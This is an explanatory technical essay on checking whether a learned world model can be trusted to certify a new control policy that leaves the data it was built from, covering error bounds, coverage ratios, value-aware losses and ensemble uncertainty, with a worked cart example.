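# Validating a World Model Outside the Data Distribution of the Policy Being Verified

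## What is being validated, and why past data may not be enough

An AI system that acts in an environment, such as a robot, a power-grid controller or a software agent, follows a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions based on what the system has observed so far. Engineers can test a policy by running it, or they can analyze it against a world model, a mathematical description of how the environment responds to actions. A certificate is a proof that the policy, when run in the world model, violates a safety requirement with at most some small probability. The world model is often built from data recorded while an older system or a human operator was in control, but the certificate concerns a new policy that behaves differently. The certificate then depends on predictions for situations that rarely appear in the data, and someone has to decide whether to trust those predictions.

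A state describes everything about the current situation that affects what happens next, and an action is what the system does in that state. A stochastic world model gives the probabilities of the possible next states for each state and action. Running a policy in the model can therefore produce many possible histories, some of which end badly, and the certificate sets an upper limit on the total probability of the bad ones.

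### What a certificate covers

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives a general framework for certificates of this kind, with three parts. The world model describes the environment. The safety specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each combination of a policy and a world model, such as the probability that the policy completes a run in that model without a collision. The verifier is an algorithm that computes, bounds or estimates this number. A system qualifies as "guaranteed safe" when the verifier's result falls within a preset acceptable range. In the formal definition, the world model may return a set of probability distributions for a state and action, which lets its builders represent uncertainty about which one is right.

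A proof has an advantage over a test because it covers every history that is possible in the model, including those that nobody thought to simulate. But Dalrymple and colleagues define the guarantee only "with respect to the world model". Their definition also requires the model to represent every future effect that bears on the specification and, where feasible, to overestimate the possibilities. The verifier cannot check this requirement because it takes the model as an input, so a proof can be valid even if the model is wrong.

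One argument for the framework is that ordinary testing relies on deployment resembling the test conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues think engineers should assume that conditions will shift, partly because the use of powerful AI creates unprecedented situations. But a world model learned from data also relies on deployment resembling that data, and they warn that many machine-learning methods are prone to being confidently wrong in novel situations. They also address the objection that the world is too complex to model well enough. They reply that a proof can account for the model's uncertainty, and that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. This seems right as an answer to the general objection, but it leaves open how to check those assumptions, and the data used to build the model may be poorly suited to checking it.

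The question matters more as proofs become easier to produce. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme built on these ideas, due to end in late 2027. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the agency dropped a plan to pay for specialized AI systems in this area because general-purpose models looked likely to supply many of the needed abilities by default. In the programme's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann expects that as proof search scales up, trust will concentrate in the specifications and the surrounding assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* points out that an error in a reused learned model can spread to every system trained in it and every certification based on it, and concludes that the model must be validated before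 it is used.

### An error rate and the steps behind it

Dalrymple and colleagues calculate how a certificate might carry over to reality. Suppose the specification covers n steps, and there is reason to believe that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If a policy provably satisfies the specification in the model, it should satisfy it in the real world with probability at least (1−ε)^n.

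The reasoning goes step by step. At the first step the model is right with probability at least 1−ε. If it has been right so far, it is right at the next step with probability at least 1−ε again, and multiplying these factors over n steps gives (1−ε)^n. As long as the model is right at every step, the real run is one of the histories that the proof already covers. With ε = 0.001, a run of 20 steps keeps 98% of the assurance, while a run of 1,000 steps keeps only 37%. If the certificate itself allows a small probability of violation, that probability comes off as well. (The simulation lemma, a standard result on how one-step errors accumulate, has the general form.)

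Everything in this calculation depends on whose steps ε describes. Three definitions make the point precise. The behavior policy is the policy whose actions produced the logged data; it may be a human, an older controller or a mixture of several. The target policy is the new one that the certificate is about. And the visitation distribution of a policy records how often it visits each pair of state and action. For runs of n steps, a policy π has the visitation distribution

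d_π(s, a) = (1/n) · Σ_t Pr(s_t = s and a_t = a), summing over the steps t = 1 to n.

For runs without a fixed end, *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) uses a version of the visitation distribution that gives later steps less and less weight. Whether or not runs have a fixed end, the distribution depends on the environment as well as the policy, so a policy has one visitation distribution in reality and another in the model. Before deployment, engineers can simulate only the one in the model.

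The model's error at a state-action pair can be expressed as a total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the model's probability for any event at the next step and that event's real probability. Averaging this distance over d_π gives the model's error under policy π, so the same model can have a different average error under each policy. Engineers can most easily use their logs to estimate the error under the behavior policy, but the certificate requires the error under the target policy.

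### The cart example

An example with invented numbers shows how much these two can differ. A cart makes runs of up to 20 steps, and a collision ends the run. At each step the controller chooses to go slow or fast. The real risk of a collision is 0.0001 per slow step and 0.02 per fast step. The old controller was cautious, so only about 100 of its 10,000 logged steps (1%) are fast.

The chance that none of those 100 fast steps contains a collision is 0.98^100, or about 13%. In that case, the log contains perhaps one collision in 10,000 steps and no evidence that speed matters. A world model that assigns a risk of 0.0001 to both speeds fits this log very well. Engineers who set aside part of the log, fit the model to the rest and compare its predictions with the held-out part will find no fault, even if they run the test correctly, because no part of the log contains a fast collision. In the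 other 87% of cases, the log does contain fast collisions, but usually only one to three, which barely change a score averaged over all 10,000 steps.

A new policy goes fast 90% of the time. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume both policies pick the speed at random at each step, each with its own probability of going fast.

| | Old controller | New policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of fast steps | 1% | 90% |
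| Model's average one-step error | 0.0002 | 0.018 |
| Lower limit (1−ε)^20 at that error | 99.6% | about 70% |
| Collision within 20 steps, in the model | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Collision within 20 steps, in reality | 0.6% | about 30% |

The model underestimates the collision risk by 0.0199 on every fast step and is exact on slow ones. The new policy takes fast steps 90 times as often as the old controller did, so the average error is 90 times as large. In the model, the new policy collides in 1−0.9999^20, or 0.2%, of its 20-step runs. In reality, its average risk per step is about 0.018, and it collides in about 30% of runs.

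A certificate stating that fewer than 1% of runs end in a collision would have a valid proof but be badly wrong about the cart. Using the error from the logs in Dalrymple and colleagues' formula makes things worse, because it gives 99.6%, which looks like independent support for the certificate. With the error under the new policy, the formula gives about 70%, close to the real rate of collision-free runs.

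### Old data, new territory and safety

In cases like this, it is easy to confuse the model's accuracy on the old data, its accuracy where the new policy goes, and the safety of the new policy. The cart's model is accurate on the old data but not where the new policy goes, and the new policy is unsafe.

Good results on old data can hide a particular defect, which Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, studied by training world models on expert demonstrations of one task and testing them on other goals in the same environment. They chose the new goals so that each state and each action was familiar by itself and only the combinations were rare. In one environment, Push-T, an agent has to push a block into position. When the demonstrating expert is far from the block, it nearly always moves toward it, so a model can learn what usually happens next from the state alone and ignore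 the action. In symbols, the model can fit

T^π(s′ | s) = Σ_a π(a | s) · T(s′ | s, a),

the real dynamics T averaged over the expert's habits π, in place of T(s′ | s, a) itself. Where the expert always does the same thing, no test on the expert's data can tell the two apart. The cart model, with its single risk for both speeds, has the same defect.

Nam and colleagues looked for this by feeding the models different actions from the same state. The predictions changed less in regions where the goal had most constrained the expert's behavior. This fits the explanation, although they caution that a prediction with low sensitivity to the action is not necessarily wrong. How much the new goals hurt accuracy depended heavily on the physics. In tasks that involve contact with objects, prediction error often rose by one to three orders of magnitude, even for models that received the true physical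 state instead of images. For free movement the error rose far less, and in some cases it was no higher than on the original task. The model may therefore still work where a policy leaves the data, but accuracy on the logs cannot establish whether it does.

A world model's accuracy can also fall while the policy is still learning. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language-model agent on ScienceWorld, a set of text-based science tasks, with a world model that predicted the text the environment would return after each action. In one run, they froze the world model after a warm-up phase and kept training the policy. On the steps the policy took, the world model's share of exactly correct predictions fell from 81% early in this period to 68% at the end. In three other runs, world models that kept learning from the policy's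 new steps stayed at 84–86%. Only one run used a frozen model, and the updated models trained on more data as well as more relevant data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the distribution shift.

In the same experiment, the frozen model predicted only about half of the steps that end an episode, while the updated models predicted 73–75% of them. This less conspicuous result may matter more for safety. The frozen model was already missing half of these steps in the first phase, when its overall accuracy was 81%. Average accuracy over all steps is a poor measure of how well a model predicts the rare steps that decide how a run turns out, which are usually the ones that matter in safety work. Collisions are also a tiny share of the cart's steps.

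The new policy can be unsafe even if the model is accurate where the policy goes, since an accurate model may show that it is dangerous, and it can be safe even if the model is inaccurate. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) gives two examples in which the size of the prediction error is a poor guide to its effect on decisions. In the first, an error of size ε, however small, makes the worse of two actions look better, so planning with the model picks the wrong one. The loss from that choice is proportional to ε, so the error is a bigger problem when choosing between two similar policies than when setting an upper limit on one policy's accident rate. In the second, the model is as wrong as it can be about the effect of a final action, but every policy has the same value in the model as in reality because only the initial action affects the reward.

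Safety also depends on parts of the system that a model of the dynamics may leave out. For example, a cart with a perfect collision model can still hit a wall if its camera is dirty. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) traces unsafe decisions to errors in observation, memory, execution and feedback, as well as in the predicted dynamics. Yu concludes that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish safety.

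### Why optimization makes the gap worse

When engineers optimize a policy in a world model, the model's mistakes influence where the policy goes. Ordinary distribution shift, such as a change of season or a move to another building, happens independently of those mistakes. Ross and Bagnell describe how the problem arises when a method collects one batch of data, fits a model and then computes the best policy for it. If the data rarely cover some region, the model may greatly overestimate how well a policy would do there, and optimization can then favor a policy that goes to that region. They show that when the data come only from an existing policy, the mismatch between the data and the states the new policy visits can be arbitrarily large, and the new policy can be arbitrarily worse than the old one.

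The cart's world model predicts that driving fast is as safe as driving slowly and finishes the work sooner, so an optimizer will choose to drive fast. If the model had instead wrongly predicted that driving fast was deadly, the optimizer would have avoided it, and the error would have slowed the work but caused no collisions. Optimization favors errors that make dangerous actions look advantageous, an effect known as model exploitation. Sampling the model's errors without regard to the policy will therefore tend to understate the errors that occur under that policy.

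### The order of the work

Anyone deciding whether to trust such a certificate first needs a tolerance for the model's error under the new policy, above which the certificate is no longer useful. The next step is to find the states and actions that the new policy visits and the log lacks, because tests on logged data cannot cover them. Where the log contains relevant steps, even a few, engineers can give those steps more weight and use them to test the model, or to estimate the policy's safety without a model. Where it contains none, the model's predictions rest only on assumptions, which need to be examined separately. Engineers also need to search for model errors that the policy exploits, because the policy comes from an optimizer. They can then run the verifier on the worst model that the data still allow, and if the policy fails, the failure helps show which new data to collect. Trials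 in the real environment come last, when there is some reason to think that collisions will not be frequent.

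## Setting the accuracy the certificate needs

A certificate limits the probability of a violation in the world model, but the people who approve the system need a limit that holds in reality. The difference between the model's violation probability and the limit required in reality is the allowance for model error. For the cart, suppose that fewer than 1% of 20-step runs may end in a collision. The new policy collides in 0.2% of runs in the model, so the real rate can be almost 0.8 percentage points higher without breaking the limit. This allowance covers a whole run, but engineers mostly compare the model with data one step at a time, so they have to convert the allowance into an error tolerance for a single step.

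### The error of one step

Total variation distance, the largest gap in probability for any event, is easy to compute when there are only two outcomes. On a fast step, the cart either collides or it does not. The real probabilities are 0.02 and 0.98, and the model's are 0.0001 and 0.9999. They differ by 0.0199 on each outcome, so the distance is 0.0199. For any number of outcomes,

TV(P, Q) = ½ · Σ_x |P(x) − Q(x)|.

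The factor ½ corrects for double counting, because probability missing from one outcome must be added to others. Some authors leave it out, so a tolerance copied from one paper into another's formula can be off by a factor of two.

The derivation below uses the fact that if every outcome has a score between 0 and 1, the average scores under P and Q differ by at most TV(P, Q). Here, the score of a state is the probability that a run continuing from it violates the specification.

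### Adding up the errors of a run

The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in work on efficient exploration, turns one-step errors into a bound for the whole run. The proof replaces the model's dynamics with the real ones, one step at a time. Suppose the policy and the starting state are the same in both, and the state records whether a violation has already happened. Now imagine a hybrid run in which the model generates the first j steps and the real environment generates the rest, and let W_j be the probability that this run violates the specification. Then W_n is the violation probability in the model and W_0 is the real one. To get from one to the other, replace the last model step with a real step, then the one before it, and so on:

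W_0 − W_n = Σ_j (W_{j−1} − W_j), summing over j = 1 to n.

Each term compares two hybrids that differ only at step j. Both use the model for the first j−1 steps, so they reach step j with the same probabilities for the state s and the action a. One then draws the next state s′ from the real dynamics P, and the other draws it from the model P̂. After that, both continue in the real environment. If u_j(s′) is the real probability that a run in state s′ after step j ends up violating the specification, then

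W_{j−1} − W_j = E[ Σ_s′ (P(s′ | s, a) − P̂(s′ | s, a)) · u_j(s′) ],

where the expectation is over the states and actions that the policy reaches at step j in the model. Since u_j lies between 0 and 1, the size of this term is at most the expected total variation distance at that step. Adding up the n terms gives

|real violation probability − model's violation probability| ≤ n · ε̄,

where ε̄ is the model's average one-step error over the policy's visitation distribution in the model. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Framework for Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantees*, use the same replacement argument to prove a general version, which they call the telescoping lemma. If the model also gets the starting states wrong, the total variation distance between the two starting distributions comes on top.

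For the cart, the bound is 20 × 0.018, or about 0.36, and the true gap is about 0.30. The bound is higher because it counts every collision the model misses as an extra violation, although some of those runs would have collided later anyway.

To keep the bound within the allowance, ε̄ can be at most the allowance divided by n. For the cart, an allowance of 0.008 over 20 steps gives a tolerance of 0.0004 per step. The model's error under the new policy is about 45 times that, but its error under the old controller was 0.0002, within the tolerance. An engineer could therefore calculate the right tolerance, compare it with an error measured on the log, and wrongly approve the certificate.

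The sum also works as a budget. Each kind of step uses an amount equal to the model's error on it times the expected number of such steps per run. In the model, the new policy takes about 18 fast steps and 2 slow ones per run. An error of 0.001 would therefore use 0.002 of the budget on slow steps but 0.018 on fast steps, which is more than twice the whole budget. A situation that arises for a single step in one run out of 1,000 can use at most 0.001, however wrong the model is about it.

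One way to enlarge the budget is to hold the policy to a stricter limit in the model than in reality. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, calculate that for policies trained in a simulator, the margin of safety in reality is at least the difference between the two limits, minus a bound on the gap between simulator and reality and a small allowance for costs that arise after the recorded part of a run. For the cart, this would raise the tolerance only from 0.0004 to 0.0005, even if the new policy never collided in the model. Tangri and Calliess also point out that the gap reduces the margin only when the simulator is optimistic. The bound includes errors in both directions, so a model that exaggerates a danger uses up budget without making the policy less safe.

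### Where the errors have to be small

The expectation in the bound is over the states and actions that the policy visits inside the model. Engineers can therefore simulate the policy before deployment and list where the model has to be accurate, and how often the policy goes there. For the cart, fast steps make up 90% of that list. Simulation cannot show how large the model's errors are there, because that depends on the real dynamics.

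The model only needs to be checked at the places the policy visits in the model, even though the real system may end up somewhere else. Suppose a door is always shut in a robot's model, but in reality it is sometimes open and leads to a staircase. The simulated robot never reaches the staircase, so the staircase is not on the list of places to check. But a real run can only get there through a step at the door, where the model gives the wrong probabilities, and the door is on the list. The bound already counts each run that departs from the model at the door as a possible violation, so it needs no further term for what happens on the stairs.

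The replacement argument also works in the opposite order, with real steps first and model steps afterwards. The expectation is then over the states the policy visits in reality. This version is more precise for the cart. Collisions cut real runs to about 17 steps on average, and 17 × 0.018 is about 0.30, almost exactly the true gap. But that average depends on the real collision rate, which nobody knows before deployment.

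Luo and colleagues had this problem with a bound that averages over real visits. To use it while optimizing a policy, they would have needed new data from the real environment for every candidate policy. They replaced the candidate's visits with those of a nearby reference policy and added a term that grows with the difference between the two policies. This can work when a policy changes in small steps, but the cart's new policy is too different from the old one.

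The version that averages over model visits suits cases where a trial is dangerous. *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (2025), which concerns taking patients off machines that support their circulation, uses it to get a lower bound on a policy's real performance. The calculation runs the policy in the model and subtracts a penalty for the model's error at each step. If the penalty comes from a model's own estimate of its error, the bound is only as reliable as that estimate.

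### Long runs and the tight version of the lemma

Many papers state the lemma for runs without a fixed end, in which a cost t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one. The discount factor γ is below 1, and 1/(1−γ) acts as an effective run length: 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 steps for γ = 0.99. If each step can cost up to c, then

|real cost − model's cost| ≤ c · γ · ε̄ / (1−γ)².

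One factor of 1/(1−γ) arises because a longer run has more steps at which the model can be wrong. The other arises because an error early in the run can change all the later costs, which add up to at most c/(1−γ). *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) illustrates the scale with a simplified bound. If δ is the largest one-step distance anywhere, the ranking errors this bound allows grow as 100δ at γ = 0.9 and as 10,000δ at γ = 0.99. The paper also derives a horizon within which serious misranking of policies cannot occur.

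The bound for a certificate about the probability of a violation lacks the second factor of n, because a run either violates the specification or does not, so its total "cost" is at most 1. This is why the bound for the cart grows in proportion to n. For a certificate about accumulated harm, such as the expected number of near misses, the bound grows with n squared, so the model must be more accurate for the same run length.

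The standard discounted bound can exceed the largest gap that is possible at all. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace this to the usual proof, which in effect lets the model misplace a fresh share δ of the total probability at every step, until the shares add up to more than 1. They track the overlap instead, meaning the probability that the two distributions have in common. If the one-step distance is at most δ in every state, at least a fraction 1−δ of the overlap survives each step, so at least (1−δ)^t remains after t steps. When the model gets the costs themselves right and each is between 0 and 1, the new bound is

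1/(1−γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1−δ)).

With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.02, the older bound allows a gap of 198, although the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100. The new bound is about 66. Lobel and Parr also show that no smaller bound can hold in general. In their example, one system stays forever in a state with a reward of 1 per step, while the other has a probability δ at each step of moving to a state with zero reward that it can never leave. The gap between the two systems equals the bound.

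For the probability of a violation within n steps, the overlap argument gives a gap of at most 1−(1−δ)^n. This is the (1−ε)^n rule of Dalrymple and colleagues in another form, now with a proof and with total variation distance as the measure of error. For the cart it gives 0.30, compared with 0.36 from the sum. But δ must bound the error in every state, while the sum needs only an average. Suppose a model is exact on 19 steps of a run and completely wrong on one. The run could be certain to end in a violation. The average error is 0.05, so the sum gives 20 × 0.05 = 1, which correctly leaves no assurance. Putting the same average into the power formula would wrongly leave 0.95^20, or 36%, of the assurance. Either formula works for the cart because its average error is the same at every step until a collision.

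The tight version mainly improves the bound when errors are already too large for a strict certificate. For the cart's allowance of 0.008, it raises the tolerance from 0.000400 to 0.000402. It also helps little with long runs under strict limits. If at most one run in a million may end in a violation and each run has 1,000 steps, the average one-step error has to be below one in a billion, and counting events in a log of ordinary size cannot establish that.

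### Why the usual accuracy scores can mislead

Developers usually judge a stochastic model by its average log-likelihood, which is the average logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. This score is only weakly related to the tolerance above. If the cart's log contains no fast collision, the wrong model scores higher than a perfect one, because it gives the 100 uneventful fast steps a combined probability of 0.99, while the true probabilities give them only 0.13. If the log does contain fast collisions, the perfect model scores higher, but typically by only about 0.001 per step (in natural logarithms), averaged over the whole log.

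Squaring makes errors in small probabilities look even less important. The model's error of 0.0199 on fast steps becomes about 0.0004 when squared. An engineer who averaged the squared error over the new policy's own steps and compared it with the tolerance of 0.0004 would wrongly pass the model. The choice of error measure also matters in training. Luo and colleagues tested two training losses on five simulated locomotion tasks, the distance between predicted and actual states and the square of that distance, and the squared version did significantly worse on four of them. They measured reward, however, and accident frequency may respond differently.

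Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They found that a model's one-step likelihood does not always correlate with how well a controller built on it performs. A model can be good enough for a task without being accurate everywhere, and high overall accuracy can hide large errors in the few places that matter. A certificate for a robot that shares space with people would also need a model of those people, and the problem may extend to such models. According to *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026), it is an open question whether the usual scores for these models can identify the ones useful for training robots.

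Total variation distance has the opposite fault, because it also counts errors that don't affect safety. If a model predicts a cart's position with certainty and is off by a millimeter, the distance is 1, the largest possible value, because the predicted and real positions are different outcomes. The same happens if the model gets the color of a passing box wrong. If the state is a camera image, a model could predict collisions perfectly and still have a distance close to 1 at every step, which would make the bound useless after one step. Likelihood has a related weakness. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that training a model to reproduce pixels penalizes errors in visual detail even if the detail doesn't affect the reward.

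### Weighting errors by their consequences

The derivation of the lemma already contains a more selective measure. Before total variation distance comes in, the error at a step is

| Σ_s′ (P(s′ | s, a) − P̂(s′ | s, a)) · u(s′) |,

the difference that the model's mistake makes to the probability of a later violation. A wrong color changes nothing in this expression, while a missed collision counts almost in full. Researchers call a training loss of this kind value-aware, because they usually apply it to a value function, the total reward that a policy can expect from each state. For a certificate, the probability of a violation takes the place of the reward.

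*Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the main difficulty with the original version, which Farahmand and colleagues proposed in 2017. The loss depends on a value function that is unknown while the model is still learning, so Farahmand and colleagues penalized the worst case across a class of possible value functions. If the class contains every function with values between 0 and 1, the worst case is the total variation distance again. A smaller class gives a more lenient measure but covers fewer specifications.

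One common choice is the class of functions that change by at most C per unit of distance between states. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the worst case is then C times the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. An error of a millimeter then counts as C times a millimeter instead of the maximum. But Luo and colleagues call this kind of smoothness a strong assumption, and it is least plausible near an accident. A millimeter can separate a cart that passes a shelf from one that hits it, so C may have to be very large.

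Another option is to use the current estimate of the value function and update it during training. This ties the model to one policy and one specification. A model that misjudges grip at high speed may be accurate enough for a policy that always brakes before corners, but the next policy may depend on that prediction. Adding a second requirement, such as a limit on battery use, makes errors matter that did not matter before. An organization that reuses one world model for many certificates has to repeat the check each time or meet the stricter standard of total variation distance. Even for a single policy, the version of the lemma that averages over model visits contains the real violation probability u, which engineers do not know. The version that averages over real visits contains the model's u, which they can compute, but they do not know the real visits.

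The way developers estimate the loss can also make a model overconfident. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that the usual sample-based losses do not reliably recover the right model when the model is stochastic, even with data that cover every state and action. These losses compare the value of a next state drawn from the model with the value of the state that actually followed. On average, the squared difference includes the variance of the model's predictions, so training favors models with too little randomness.

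The cart shows why this matters for safety. A collision has the value 1 and any other outcome has the value 0. If the real collision probability is p and the model's is q, the expected squared difference is p + q − 2pq. For any p below one half, this is smallest at q = 0, so training on fast steps would push the model toward predicting no collisions. Voelcker and colleagues correct this by drawing at least two next states from the model, using them to estimate the model's variance, and subtracting that variance from the loss. For the cart, the corrected loss is smallest when q equals p.

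Even a corrected value-aware loss is an average over the data. It changes how much each kind of error counts, but it still weights each state and action by how often they appear in the log, where the cart's fast steps are rare.

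## Finding where the new policy leaves the data

The error tolerance applies to the steps that the new policy takes, so engineers need to know which of those steps the log covers. They simulate the policy many times in the world model and record every state and action. They then sort the records by situation (fast or slow, loaded or empty) and count how often each situation occurs in the simulation and in the log. In 1,000 simulated runs of the cart, about 18,000 of the nearly 20,000 steps are fast, compared with 100 of the 10,000 logged steps.

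The gap the engineers find depends on how they categorize the cart's steps. If they sorted the steps by location only, they would find no gap, because the cart drives down the same aisles at both speeds. If they treated every camera image as its own category, everything in the simulation would look new.

### Errors in the map

The result shows where the policy goes in the model, so a model error early in a run makes the result wrong for the rest of that run. The cart takes about 18 fast steps per run in the model but about 15 in reality, because of collisions.

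The map can also understate how much of a run falls outside the data. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on images of a simulated car, with no data from inside one hazardous region. When the imagined car drove into that region, the model made it jump to a safe place elsewhere. A map made from such runs would show a moment outside the data followed by many ordinary steps.

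*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht et al., 2026) reports a more gradual version of this in a widely used type of model that predicts a compressed internal state instead of images. On four simulated control tasks, the researchers started 50-step imagined runs from unfamiliar states. The model's estimated uncertainty began high and soon fell to its usual level, while the error in the predicted body positions grew. The runs seemed to drift toward regions with plenty of training data, and the model predicted higher rewards than the same actions earned in the simulator. The drift is less certain than the mismatch between uncertainty and error, because the paper presents it as an observation from plots.

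Engineers should therefore look for the first unfamiliar step in each simulated run. If they account for the model's error there, the simulation lemma's bound covers the later steps. The share of runs with at least one unfamiliar step is more informative than the share of unfamiliar steps, because one badly predicted step can determine a run's outcome.

### The coverage ratio

For each state-action pair, engineers can divide its frequency under the target policy, d_π(s, a), by its frequency in the data, μ(s, a). The largest of these ratios is the concentrability coefficient:

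C = max d_π(s, a) / μ(s, a), over all pairs (s, a).

It converts an error measured on the log into a limit on the error under the new policy. If ε(s, a) is the model's one-step error, then

Σ d_π · ε = Σ μ · (d_π / μ) · ε ≤ C · Σ μ · ε.

For the cart, the ratio is 90 for fast steps and about 0.1 for slow ones. Multiplying the log's average error by the larger ratio, 90 × 0.0002, gives 0.018, which is the new policy's average error. The limit is exact here because all of the error is on fast steps. If the same average error came from slow steps, which the new policy takes much less often, the limit would be far too high.

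This route meets the tolerance of 0.0004 only if the average error on the log is below 0.0004/90, or about 0.000004. The log's 100 fast steps are too few to establish that. Even if none of them ends in a collision, the data are compatible with a collision risk of up to 3% per fast step at the usual 95% confidence level. An engineer who estimated the log error as zero and multiplied it by 90 would get zero despite this possible risk.

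The average form of the coefficient is less sensitive to rare situations. *Importance Weighted Actor-Critic for Optimal Conservative Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) measures coverage with a version of this kind, based on the squared ratio:

C₂ = √( Σ μ · (d_π / μ)² ).

The sum under the root equals the average ratio over the target policy's own steps. For the cart this is about 81, so C₂ is 9. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error under the new policy is at most C₂ times the root-mean-square error on the log, here 9 × 0.002, which is again 0.018. Now suppose the policy spent one step in 100,000 in a situation with a ratio of 1,000. That would raise the worst-case coefficient from 90 to 1,000 but add only 0.01 to the average of 81. (The same average determines the effective sample size of a reweighted log, the number of equally weighted steps that would be about as informative.)

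These coefficients come from the theory of offline reinforcement learning, which studies how to find a good policy from a fixed log. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* gives a sufficient amount of data that grows in proportion to the worst-case coefficient of the best policy. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that nobody can compute this coefficient exactly from data, because the best policy is unknown. Verification is easier in this respect because the policy is already fixed, so engineers can use its simulated frequencies for d_π.

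A certificate also requires coverage only for the policy being certified. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) contrasts the coefficient for a single policy with the uniform coefficient, which is the largest value over all policies and is often much bigger. An organization that wants to certify any future policy with the same model would need the uniform coefficient to be small.

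### New actions, new states and missing data

The ratio for a pair is the product of a ratio for the state and a ratio for the action in that state:

d_π(s, a) / μ(s, a) = [d_π(s) / μ(s)] · [π(a | s) / π_b(a | s)],

where π_b is the behavior policy. The cart's problem lies entirely in the second factor, because it takes unfamiliar actions in familiar states. Engineers can look for this without a simulation, by giving the new policy the logged states and comparing its choices with those in the log. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, call it the action-coverage gap. In their account, a driving model trained on human driving is reliable only for combinations of situation and action that the drivers actually produced, while the policy under test chooses its own.

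Unfamiliar states usually result from a series of actions, each of which may be only slightly unusual. If the old controller turned left at half of all junctions and the new policy always does, the action ratio is only 2 at each junction. But a place the robot reaches only after ten left turns in a row has a state ratio of 2^10, or 1,024. Finding such places requires full runs, so it depends on the model.

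Where the old policy never goes, μ is zero and the ratio is undefined. The coefficient is then treated as infinite, and the *Survey* notes that no algorithm can guarantee a better policy than the old one. This is called a support failure. A finite log alone cannot confirm one, because a pair may be missing by chance. A pair that makes up one step in 10,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from 10,000 independently drawn steps, and more logging under the old controller would eventually record it. But if the old controller had a hard speed limit, its data would never include a step above that limit. The controller's code or operating rules may show which case applies.

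### Classifiers and distances

Counting doesn't work when states are images or long lists of sensor readings, because hardly any two are alike. One alternative is to train a classifier to tell simulated steps from logged ones. If it is trained on equal numbers of both and correctly estimates the probability p that a step is simulated, the coverage ratio is p/(1−p). For the cart, 9,000 of the 10,000 simulated steps are fast, compared with 100 of the 10,000 logged steps, so p for a fast step is 9,000/9,100 and the ratio is 90.

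Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) used this method in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* on data with five features per example. One of the classifiers, a random forest, gave a probability of exactly 1 in about 2% of cases, which makes the ratio infinite, so they limited its output to between 0.01 and 0.99. This limit keeps the calculation stable, but with equal sample sizes it also caps the ratio at 99, so a place with no data at all would look only slightly worse than the cart's fast steps. When the aim is to find gaps in the data, the capped cases are the ones to inspect.

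Classifiers can also respond to differences unrelated to the policy. *Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026) found that live images from a simulator differed measurably from recorded images of the same task. Passing the live images through the recordings' video codec removed about two thirds of the difference. A classifier trained on the unprocessed images might have learned to detect compression.

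Another approach measures how far each simulated step is from the nearest logged steps, or from the bulk of the data, usually in the internal features of a neural network. It assumes that nearby points behave alike and that the features include whatever matters for safety. The cart's log contains 100 fast steps, so a new fast step may be at distance zero from the data, although 100 steps are far too few to measure the risk. Friction is not visible in a single image, so the distance between images cannot be used to detect a change in it.

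Seo and colleagues built several safety monitors for the simulated car from 1,000 safe runs. They tested them on safe states and on states from which the car could no longer avoid an unseen hazard. One monitor measured how common the predicted state was and caught 56% of the unsafe states. Including the action raised this to 87%. The model tends to turn an unfamiliar situation into a familiar-looking internal state, so the prediction alone can fail to show that the input was unusual. A monitor based on disagreement between several models caught 95%, but it wrongly flagged 7% of the safe states, compared with 1–2% for the other two.

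### Ensembles that agree and are wrong

An ensemble is a set of models trained on the same data with different random starting weights, and often on different random samples of the data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines their disagreement as

u(s, a) = (1/M) · Σ_m ‖f_m(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖²,

where f_m is the prediction of model m, M is the number of models and f̄ is their average. Plentiful data should force the models to agree, and where data are thin they should extrapolate differently. Disagreement then indicates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and not from randomness in the environment. Some planning methods subtract it from the reward as a penalty.

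The weak point is the assumption that models extrapolate differently. If the cart's log contains no fast collisions, neither does any random sample of it. Every model in the ensemble then learns that driving fast is harmless, so their predictions agree.

Several studies from 2026 measured how well disagreement tracks a model's errors when the actions change. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) tested an ensemble of five models of a simulated running robot. With actions from a policy trained for the task, the rank correlation between the models' disagreement and their error was 0.678 (1 would be a perfect ranking). With random actions it was 0.027, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Vakalis then varied the starting situations and the actions separately, and the relationship weakened as either moved away from what was usual for the policy.

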